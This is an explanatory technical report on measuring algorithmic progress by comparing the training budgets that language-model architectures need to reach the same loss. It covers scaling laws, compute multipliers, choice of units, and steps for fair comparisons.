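# Comparing language-model architectures by the training each needs to reach the same loss, and what this shows about algorithmic progress

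## What it means to need less training for the same loss

The architecture of a language model is the way its calculations are arranged, including what kinds of layers it has and how information passes from one to the next. Most current models use some version of the transformer, and researchers regularly propose changes to it or replacements for it. They often judge a proposal by how much more training the older design, called the baseline, would need to reach the same prediction error. The result is a multiplier, so 1.5 means the baseline needs 1.5 times as much training as the new design. Most estimates of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed for a given performance, also rely on such ratios.

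### Training, loss and compute

Developers build a language model mainly through pre-training. They split a very large body of text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and run them through a neural network. A procedure called an optimizer gradually adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

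At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy, which is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.17 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 11.4% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.14 to about 11.8%. Researchers normally measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that memorising does not help.

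Computation has its own unit, the FLOP, which is one floating-point operation such as a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb links it to the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to 6N. For Chinchilla, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule leaves out a part of the transformer's computation that grows with the length of the text in view, but this part is small when the network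 is wide compared with that length. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and token positions, from N, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference.

### Two ways to read a pair of loss curves

Two architectures can be compared by plotting loss against training budget, with a horizontal axis on which each step multiplies the budget by ten. Each architecture's curve falls as the budget grows and slowly flattens. The better architecture's curve lies below the other.

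There are two ways to measure the distance between them. Draw a vertical line at one budget, and the gap is a difference in loss. Say that at 10²² FLOP the baseline stands at 2.525 nats and the new architecture at 2.500, a difference of 1%. Draw instead a horizontal line at 2.500. It meets the new architecture's curve at 10²² FLOP and the baseline's further to the right, at perhaps 1.55 × 10²² FLOP. The gap is now a ratio of budgets, 1.55. (These numbers are invented, but they follow from a formula and a measured exponent that come up below.)

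A real pair of models shows the same contrast. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with a hybrid of about the same size. The hybrid replaces three out of four attention layers, which draw directly on earlier tokens, with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of fixed size. At the end of pre-training the transformer had a loss of 2.17 and the hybrid 2.14. The difference was only 0.03, but on web text from the Common Crawl archive the hybrid reached the transformer's loss with 35% fewer training tokens.

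Researchers mostly prefer the horizontal reading. One good reason is that it compares training budgets, which can be stated in dollars, unlike nats of loss. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an innovation with a multiplier of 2, which lets a developer spend $5 million for coding performance that used to cost $10 million. He reports that frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and once in a while 10. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) converts losses into amounts of data because its researchers think that comparing the losses directly gives a misleading impression of the improvement. The ratio of budgets also doesn't depend on the units of loss. Switching from nats to bits changes every vertical gap, but the two curves still reach a given level of performance at the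 same two budgets.

The horizontal reading requires more evidence, though, because a budget ratio depends on how the baseline would perform at other budgets. Measuring a loss gap takes only one run of each architecture, while estimating a budget ratio means training the baseline at several budgets or fitting a curve to its results. If the new model beats every baseline run, the ratio has to be extrapolated beyond the data.

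### The scaling law

The usual curve is a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss from parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form that most later work uses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five numbers from a collection of training runs.

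With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), Chinchilla's size penalty is about 0.08 nats and its data penalty about 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Gopher, an earlier model with a similar compute budget, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its size penalty is lower, about 0.05, but its data penalty is 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. A compute-optimal run avoids this imbalance by splitting its budget between parameters and tokens to minimize loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' analysis, that means that as the budget grows, both should increase at about the same rate.

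If every run is compute-optimal, the formula collapses into a simpler one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra: replace D by C/6N, find the N at which the loss stops falling, and the best N turns out to be proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). Put that back into the formula and both penalties fall at the same rate, so that they merge into a single term:

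L = E + K/C^a, with a = αβ/(α+β)

The excess loss is L − E, the part above the floor, and a is the scaling exponent for compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give a ≈ 0.154. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted the simpler form directly to small transformers and got L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093. Its data and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) differ from Hoffmann and colleagues', so there is no reason to expect the same exponent.

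These formulas describe existing runs better than they predict larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law fits Hoffmann and colleagues' data well as a whole, but that its predictions for larger runs got worse the further those runs were from the smaller ones used to fit it.

### From a loss gap to a multiplier

Suppose two architectures have the same floor E and exponent a, and differ only in K. A shared E is reasonable when both are evaluated on the same text, because E depends on the text, not the model. The shared exponent is an empirical assumption, and if the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with the size of the training run.

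Train both with compute C. The baseline ends with excess loss x₀ and the new architecture with a smaller one, x₁. Now give the baseline a larger budget, M × C. Its excess loss falls by a factor of M^a, to x₀/M^a. To match the new architecture this must equal x₁, so M^a = x₀/x₁, and therefore

M = (x₀/x₁)^(1/a)

The multiplier is the ratio of the baseline's excess loss to the other model's, raised to the power 1/a, so it is sensitive to small differences in loss. With a = 0.093, the power is about 10.75. If the baseline's excess loss is 1% higher, the multiplier is 1.01 to the power 10.75, or about 1.11. If it is 5% higher, the multiplier is about 1.69.

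| Baseline's excess loss is higher by | Multiplier if a = 0.093 | Multiplier if a = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 2.79 | 1.86 |
| 20% | 7.10 | 3.27 |

Because the curves are so flat, a small reduction in loss can match the effect of a large increase in compute. With an exponent of a = 0.093, doubling the compute reduces the excess loss by only about 6%, so an architecture that achieves the same reduction without more compute is equivalent to doubling the compute.

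The percentages refer to excess loss, not total loss. In the invented example, the baseline's total loss was 1% higher, 2.525 against 2.500. With the floor E at 1.9, the excess losses are 0.625 and 0.600, a difference of 4.2%, which gives the multiplier of 1.55. With E at 1.69 and an unchanged exponent, the same two total losses give 1.39, though a proper refit would also change the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law, which has no floor and an exponent of 0.050, gives 1.22 for the same losses.

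A small error in measured loss changes the multiplier as much as a real improvement of the same size. If half of that 0.025-nat gap came from careless tuning of the baseline, the true multiplier would be 1.25 instead of 1.55. Optimizer research seems to have had this problem. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) examines claims that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. At a = 0.093, those speedups correspond to differences in excess loss of only about 3% to 7%, which a poorly chosen setting could plausibly produce. Wen and Hall blame unequal tuning and misleading evaluations. When they tuned every optimizer carefully, the best ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

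### Names for the ratio

The multiplier is the baseline's training budget divided by the new architecture's budget at the same loss, so a multiplier above 1 means the new architecture needs less training. Papers often report a percentage saving instead. A saving of x% corresponds to a multiplier of 1/(1 − x/100), so the hybrid's 35% saving in tokens is a multiplier of 1.54, not 1.35. A saving of 50% is a multiplier of 2, and one of 90% is a multiplier of 10.

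When training is measured in tokens, the multiplier is the token savings factor, a measure of data efficiency. When training is measured in compute, the multiplier is the compute-equivalent gain, which Amodei and others call a compute multiplier. The two are equal if both architectures use the same compute per token, but otherwise they can be nearly unrelated. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how far 200 million tokens would go if compute were unlimited. Its two improved recipes were 2.29 and 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard one, which does not imply that they would save compute.

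Effective compute is the physical training compute times the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed baseline. A run that uses 10²⁴ FLOP, with methods three times as efficient as the baseline's, has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes this as a shift of the curve to the left, with better software having the same effect as more compute. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret an effective compute figure.

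### Where the measure came from

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by the work they need to produce a fixed result. They compare sorting programs, for example, by counting operations. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this approach to machine learning, where papers usually reported higher scores and ignored the work needed to reach them. They argued that scores are hard to add up or compare. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points.

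Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that set off a wave of interest in neural networks, as a fixed target. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP that later architectures, mostly in public re-implementations, needed to match it. By 2019 the best, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass used half as much compute. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass used much more compute, so the total was only 4.3 times lower.

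Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that their estimate of a 44-fold efficiency gain is fragile. AlexNet spent about a third of its training on the last 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. If its developers had stopped at 78.8%, the same method would have given a 30-fold gain. Smoothing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy. The estimate is also biased downward because it starts from AlexNet and so leaves out the advance that AlexNet itself made.

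Hernandez and Brown also gave an early estimate of the growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet over the same years to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. This part of their work is more speculative, as they said, because the efficiency figure comes from image classifiers, while the largest runs of the time included systems that played Go and the video game Dota.

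Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They used it to measure the value of post-training enhancements, such as teaching a finished model to use a calculator, rather than to compare architectures. Different enhancements had been scored on different tests, so they expressed each improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. They compare how well a model trained with compute C performs with and without the enhancement. They then estimate the compute C′ needed to train an unenhanced model to the higher score, assuming compute-optimal training throughout. The gain is C′/C.

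Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can call on tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson's team estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. This doesn't make a calculator as useful overall as 20 times the training compute, because a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything.

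Architecture comparisons have a milder version of this problem. Merrill and colleagues' hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than the transformer to match its loss on web text, but 49% fewer to match its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The same two training runs therefore give multipliers of 1.54 and 1.96.

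## Choosing what to count: tokens, computation, parameters or time

The multiplier also depends on the unit of the training budget. Suppose a new architecture reaches the baseline's final loss with 30% fewer tokens but processes only 80% as many tokens per second on the same hardware. In tokens, the multiplier is 1/0.70, or 1.43. In time, the new architecture takes 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 times as long to train, so the multiplier is 1.14. At 70% of the baseline's speed, the multiplier would be 1, and at any lower speed the new architecture would take longer to train than the baseline despite needing fewer tokens.

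Two conversions cover most cases:

time multiplier = token multiplier × (new tokens per second / baseline tokens per second)

compute multiplier = token multiplier × (baseline FLOP per token / new FLOP per token)

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite a small pre-training program to make it more efficient. One rewritten program reached a certain loss in 30 minutes, after 1.004 billion tokens. The original needed about 47.6 minutes and 1.771 billion tokens to reach the same loss. The multiplier is 1.76 in tokens but 1.59 in time, because the new program processes about 10% fewer tokens per minute. Merrill and colleagues' hybrid processed tokens about as fast as the transformer during training, so its token saving carries over to time.

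Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) drew these distinctions in *BASE Layers*, which compared ways of training very large models. In their terms, sample efficiency counts tokens but not the computation needed to process each one. FLOP efficiency counts operations but not the time that the training chips (GPUs) spend exchanging data. They preferred what they called compute efficiency, the best performance obtainable from a fixed number of GPUs in a fixed time, because text was plentiful and computation was expensive. The name is confusing now because compute-equivalent gains are measured in FLOP, not GPU time.

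### What each unit is good for

Tokens are the right unit when text is scarce, and scarcity is more of a concern now than in 2021. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3% a year.

Counting floating-point operations (FLOP) works well for theory and forecasting. The count for a training run doesn't depend on the chip, so researchers can compare runs that are years apart, and scaling laws for compute already use FLOP.

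Someone paying for a training run cares about hours and money. Both reflect everything that slows the run, including slow memory and badly written code, but the result holds only for a particular machine. Lewis and colleagues warn that their results might differ on other networking equipment. If two runs use different hardware, the ratio of their times or prices reflects the hardware as well as the method. The leaderboard for nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models, ranks entries by the time they take to beat GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. According to the leaderboard's page on Mintlify, GPT-2 took 168 hours and about $43,000 to train, and people can now beat it in under 3 hours for well under $100. That is a multiplier of at least 56 in hours and 430 in dollars, and newer chips account for part of both. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a target loss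 quickly that METR (2026) uses to study AI research agents, removes the effect of newer chips by fixing the hardware at eight H100 GPUs.

Parameters matter most once training is over. A model does roughly 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, and its hardware has to hold all N parameters in memory, so a smaller model is cheaper to serve. Developers can get a smaller model with the same loss by training it for longer. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, worked out the price from Hoffmann and colleagues' form of the scaling law, with both exponents set to 0.35 and a compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. If a model has a fraction k of the compute-optimal number of parameters, the compute it needs to reach the same loss is

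C/C_opt = k × (2 − k^(−0.35))^(−1/0.35)

By this formula, training a model with 62% fewer parameters to the same loss takes 67% more FLOP and about 4.4 times as many tokens. The smaller model's multiplier is therefore 2.6 in parameters, 0.6 in FLOP and 0.23 in tokens, even though its architecture is the same.

Whether training a smaller model on more text saves compute overall depends on how much the model is used. For a compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the smaller equivalent takes an extra 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to train but saves about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token served, so it uses less compute in total after roughly 650 billion tokens. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that doubling the training compute again would remove only about another 11% of the original parameters. According to the formula, a model below about 14% of the compute-optimal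 size could not reach the target loss with any amount of text.

Researchers can choose a unit that makes their design look better, perhaps without realising it. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows that one design can scale well against parameter count while another scales much better against FLOP or speed.

### How to count FLOP

The rule C ≈ 6ND is the easiest way to count FLOP. It assumes that the model uses every parameter once per token, which is not true of many architectures. Chen and colleagues therefore measure FLOP by running the model and counting the operations in its matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention. They leave out the optimizer's updates and minor steps such as normalization.

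| Program | Parameters | FLOP per token by the 6N rule | FLOP per token as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3 million | 302 million | 239 million |
| Rewritten to use fewer parameters | 14.1 million | 85 million | 114 million |

By the 6N rule, the smaller program should do 3.6 times less computation per token than the original, but the measured figure is 2.1. This is probably because some of the original's parameters are in lookup tables, which involve almost no arithmetic, and because the smaller program uses some of its parameters more than once. One of the agents' designs stores a single layer and applies it eight times. *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out that sharing parameters in this way makes a model smaller without reducing its computation.

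Embedding parameters cause a similar problem. At the input, the model only looks up each token's row in a table, but at the output it multiplies by a whole table to score every token in the vocabulary. When the two tables are separate, Hoffmann and colleagues' method includes both and so counts multiplications at the input that never happen. Kaplan and colleagues' method excludes both and so omits the multiplication at the output. The difference can be large in small models. The first baseline in Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest in training with little data, had 2.7 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion were in the main stack of layers. The 6N rule gives 2.25 times as many FLOP with the larger number. If two architectures have the same embeddings, including them moves the ratio of their FLOP closer to 1.

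A third method is to multiply the hardware's top speed by the length of the run. Geiping and Goldstein (2022) did this in *Cramming*, which tested how good a language model they could train in one day on one GPU. Their budgets were between 5 and 13 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP), compared with 680 for BERT, the 2018 model they were trying to match. The result is an upper limit on the computation used, since no real program keeps a chip fully busy, but it represents the capacity that someone paid for.

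### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, the total it stores and the number it uses on each token, and they can differ by a factor of more than 20. A normal transformer layer contains attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only one or a few of them.

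In Lewis and colleagues' version, each token goes to one expert. The router scores each expert by comparing a list of numbers for that expert with the numbers that represent the token. A higher score makes the expert's output affect the result more strongly. If the expert helps predict the next token, training raises its score for similar tokens, so experts gradually specialise.

The difficulty is dividing tokens evenly among the experts. Each expert usually sits on its own GPU, and the whole system waits for the busiest one, while experts that receive few tokens learn little. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the loss. Lewis and colleagues instead had the router give every expert the same number of tokens during training, using the assignment with the highest total score. After training, each token goes to its highest-scoring expert.

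Their standard model had 1.3 billion parameters that every token used and 128 experts with 335 million each, or about 44 billion in total. Only about 1.6 billion were active for each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so using the total in 6ND would overstate it about 27-fold, but the memory needed depends on the total. A claim that a mixture-of-experts model beats a dense model "of the same size" is therefore unclear unless size is specified as total or active parameters. The number of tokens per parameter is ambiguous too, because with 32 experts and one expert per token, each expert trains on only about a thirty-second of the text.

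Even the active count leaves out the work of moving tokens between GPUs, which happens four times per expert layer in each training step. The number of updates per second isn't a reliable guide on its own either. Lewis and colleagues compared two earlier designs and found that the one that sends each token to a single expert made more updates per second, but the one that sends each token to two experts reached a lower loss in the same time. The size of the gains over dense models depends on the scale of training, which a later section covers.

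### Faster training with the same FLOP

Some of the most useful improvements don't reduce the FLOP needed for training. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the same attention result as ordinary code, with no less arithmetic. It works in blocks small enough to fit in the GPU's fastest memory, so the chip spends less time waiting for data. Training takes less time, but the multipliers in tokens and FLOP stay at 1.

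A clear advantage per token can also almost disappear when architectures are compared by training time. Geiping and Goldstein trained many transformer variants for a day each on the same kind of GPU. The larger models learned more from each token, but the smaller ones processed more tokens, and all of them finished at a loss of around 1.9. These losses aren't comparable with those elsewhere in this report because the models filled in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. Geiping and Goldstein made progress by looking for changes that sped up each training step while keeping the number of parameters almost the same.

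Measuring by time favours established designs. Engineers have spent years writing fast code for attention, and a new kind of layer may run slowly only because nobody has done the same for it. To limit this bias, Geiping and Goldstein avoided specialised code while choosing an architecture and switched to Dao and colleagues' fast attention only afterwards. For a prototype, FLOP are probably a better guide than time to what the design could achieve with good software, though some operations are hard to run in parallel on any current chip.

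### Unique tokens and repeated tokens

The number of tokens a model processes can be much larger than the number in its training data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the number processed as D = U × N_E, where U is the number of unique tokens and N_E is the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The usual scaling laws treat all D tokens as if none were repeated. Compute can also produce extra training text from the same source. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) groups repetition with paraphrasing and distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output.

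Chen and colleagues define "training tokens to quality" as the total number of tokens processed by the time of the first scheduled check at which the loss is below 1.05 bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They count repeated tokens every time and include those in the warm-up steps. The benchmark's data pool has about 631 million tokens, so the runs of 1.004 and 1.771 billion tokens would have gone through it about 1.6 and 2.8 times. Both used the whole pool, so the multiplier of 1.76 in processed tokens becomes 1 in unique tokens. The tokens in any preliminary training stage that a method adds also need to be counted. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) includes them when calculating token savings, since leaving them out would overstate the savings.

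Research on data-limited training makes the opposite trade, using much more compute to learn more from each unique token. Repeating the data soon stops helping on its own. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that a model with 300 million parameters eventually got worse with more passes over the same 200 million tokens, because it was memorising them. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, fixed this. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of separately trained models helped further.

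The largest gain in data efficiency in that study, 5.17 times, is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, and a single model of that size was 2.09 times as data-efficient. The single model was 140 times the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens and made eight passes over them, so it used about 1,100 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on the same data. The standard recipe also used large models and repeated data, so the 2.09-fold gain over it doesn't account for all of that extra compute. The compute needed to serve a model need not rise as much. One 300-million-parameter model trained on text from an ensemble of eight models of that size kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss.

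Q Labs' Slowrun turns this trade into a contest. Entrants have 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe how to convert a loss into a multiplier. They use a reference curve of the losses that nanochat models reach with between 100 million and 2 billion tokens, find the number of tokens at which the curve meets the new loss, and divide it by 100 million. Applying this to the records that Q Labs listed in April and May 2026 shows how quickly the price rises:

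| Time limit | Best loss | GPU-hours used | Multiplier in unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.332 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 1 hour | 3.195 | 8 | 6.1 |
| 2 hours | 3.144 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Practically unlimited | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1 |

Going from 6.1 to 12.1 took about 275 times as many GPU-hours. The one-hour limit allows about 100 times the compute of a single nanochat pass over the data.

Mandal and colleagues' own method, q0, trains a 1.8-billion-parameter model in short cycles and saves a copy after each one. The learning rate rises at the start of each cycle, which pushes the model towards a different solution, and after the first few cycles each new copy learns partly from the previous copy's predictions. A final step gives each copy a weight and combines their predictions. With 256 passes over the 100 million tokens, q0 reached a loss of 3.003, a multiplier of 12.0. A larger version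 with 960 passes reached a loss of 2.987, a multiplier of 12.9.

Applying the same conversion to average accuracy over three multiple-choice tests gives 14.2 and 16.0, but these figures are much less certain than the ones for loss. The two versions of q0 differ by less than 0.3 percentage points in average accuracy, while the standard error on each test is at least 1 point. If the errors on the three tests are independent, they could easily move the 14.2 anywhere from about 13 to 17. Loss varied by only about 0.001 between repeated runs, which would shift the loss-based figure of 12.0 by about 0.05.

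q0 processes 25.6 billion tokens in 256 passes, while the reference curve reaches the same loss at about 1.2 billion. If the models were the same size, q0 would use 21 times the compute, and the larger version about 75 times. The true ratio is probably higher, because q0 runs ten of its 30 layers five times for each token, which the 6ND rule doesn't count. The best results also combine 128 saved copies of the model, all of which must run for each prediction, though 16 copies do nearly as well.

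Mandal and colleagues also trained an ordinary ensemble of eight models for a total of 256 passes, and q0 does save compute against this baseline. It matched the ensemble's loss after about 56 passes, or 4.6 times fewer. The saving in FLOP is smaller because q0 uses more compute per pass.

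## Making the comparison fair

Small errors in loss become large errors in the multiplier, so a fair comparison depends on details that hardly matter elsewhere. Researchers need to settle the text, the tuning, the baseline recipe, the model sizes and the training schedule, in roughly that order. Most mistakes probably favour the new architecture, because its developers tend to spend more time on it than on the baseline.

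### Step 1: use the same text and the same units

Both models should train on the same data. If the new architecture gets better data, the multiplier includes the effect of the data, which can be large. Gundlach and colleagues, citing an earlier comparison of datasets, put most older web datasets within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency. Readers can easily spot this bias when a paper describes both datasets. Merrill and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter hybrid on a newer data mix than they used for its transformer counterpart. Preliminary runs on the older mix showed similar trends early in training, which is reassuring, but the newer mix could still have had a small effect on the 35% token saving.

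The comparison should also use the same held-out text and the same context length, which is how much preceding text the model can use. A model with more context has more information to predict from, so its loss is lower. If the new architecture has a context of 8,000 tokens and the baseline has 2,000, part of the gap in their losses comes from the difference in context.

Different tokenizers make losses per token impossible to compare directly. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. Bits per byte corrects for this by spreading the loss over the bytes of the original text:

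bits per byte = loss per token in nats / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose that one model has a loss of 2.6 nats per token with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.8 nats per token with tokens that average 4.5 bytes. The second model is better at predicting text, with a loss of 0.90 bits per byte compared with 0.94 for the first, even though its loss per token is higher. Training budgets measured in tokens should also be converted to bytes, because a billion of the longer tokens contain 12.5% more text.

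Bits per byte makes the scores comparable, but the tokenizer still affects how well a model learns. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate from the literature that better tokenizers give a gain of 1.68 times, but they consider it highly uncertain and leave it out of their totals. Using the same tokenizer for both models is safest.

### Step 2: tune both sides equally

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before a training run. They include the learning rate, the weight decay, the batch size (how many tokens the model processes before each update) and the length of the warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. If the new method has good settings and the baseline has poor ones, the baseline's loss is too high, which makes the multiplier too high as well.

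Many optimizer papers have used a recipe based on GPT-3 as their baseline for models with about 100 million parameters. Wen and Hall found that changing only the learning rate in this recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as the original recipe may therefore be no better than AdamW with a better learning rate.

Tuning can help a lot even when the starting settings are reasonable. For a model with 130 million parameters, Wen and Hall reduced AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263 by doubling the warmup and halving the batch size. With the floor of 1.9 and exponent of 0.093 used earlier, this reduction corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.3. The conversion is rough because those constants come from different data.

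For a fair comparison, optimizers need to be tuned separately, even similar ones. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, so any shared value would handicap one of them. Wen and Hall ran a separate search for each of 11 optimizers. They changed one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and token budget. For the next six, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters they extrapolated those settings from the smaller runs.

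Unequal tuning is often visible in a paper's description of its methods. The researchers may have used identical settings for both architectures, or searched for good settings only for the new one. Another sign is that the best value they found is at the edge of the range they tried, because a better one may lie outside it.

### Step 3: choose a strong, current baseline

A comparison can be unfair even when the baseline is well tuned, if the baseline is outdated. A multiplier over an old recipe includes every improvement made since, even those that could easily be added to the baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and Hall found that the best new optimizers were about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, but not significantly faster than NAdamW, a small variation on AdamW. Whether the new optimizers offer any saving at that size therefore depends on which of the two is the baseline.

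Faulty code can weaken a baseline too. The original test of Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup, searched for the best learning rate for AdamW, the baseline. But the code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made that learning rate much lower than normal. In Wen and Hall's experiments, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

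To catch a weak baseline, researchers can compare its loss with published results for the same data, model size and token budget, and check the shape of its scaling curve. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that a standard scaling law predicted the losses of larger runs well when they tuned the optimizer for each model size, and poorly when they did not. If a baseline's losses don't follow a smooth curve, its settings are probably wrong at some sizes.

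### Step 4: match sizes and shapes

A larger model reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, so a new architecture with extra parameters gets a higher token multiplier from its size alone. Merrill and colleagues had to adjust their hybrid model for this, because its recurrent layers have more parameters than the attention layers they replace. With the transformer's 32 attention heads (parallel units within a layer), the hybrid would have had 7.7 billion parameters against the transformer's 6.8 billion, and would have trained about 4% more slowly. With 30 heads and slightly narrower layers, it had 7.0 billion parameters and trained slightly faster than the transformer.

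Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much this mattered. At 5.5 trillion tokens, increasing a model from 6.8 to 7.7 billion parameters produces a token multiplier of about 1.27 with no change in architecture. The remaining difference, from 6.8 to 7.0 billion, produces a multiplier of about 1.06. The effect is this large because both models train on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, so matching even a small drop in loss from extra parameters would take many more tokens.

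A model's shape (its depth and width) affects the comparison, as does its size. The shape that works best for the baseline may not suit the new architecture, and copying it would then make the multiplier too low. If developers try many shapes for the new architecture and only one for the baseline, the multiplier will be too high. A paper should therefore report parameter counts, layer shapes and training speeds for both models.

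### Step 5: let every run finish its schedule

After the warmup, most schedules lower the learning rate until the end of training. A cosine schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave, from its peak to zero or a small fraction of the peak. Large updates make fast progress but keep the parameters jumping around good values. Smaller updates let them settle, which lowers the loss.

A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from partway through a run has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point, because its learning rate hasn't finished decaying. Halfway through a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, for example, the learning rate is still at 55% of the peak. If the baseline's loss comes from such a checkpoint and the new architecture's from a finished run, the multiplier is too high. If the new architecture passes the baseline's final loss partway through its own schedule, the multiplier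 is too low, because a shorter run with its own decay would have reached that loss sooner.

Comparing two runs at the same point before training ends can be misleading. Wen and Hall found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so the run that leads halfway through may finish behind. They recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

The simplest remedy is to do a separate run for every budget, each with its own complete learning-rate decay. This roughly doubled the compute that Porian and colleagues needed for an experiment. A warmup-stable-decay schedule needs less compute. It holds the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only in a short final phase. The constant phase doesn't depend on when training will end, so one long run can produce finished models at several budgets, with a short decay for each.

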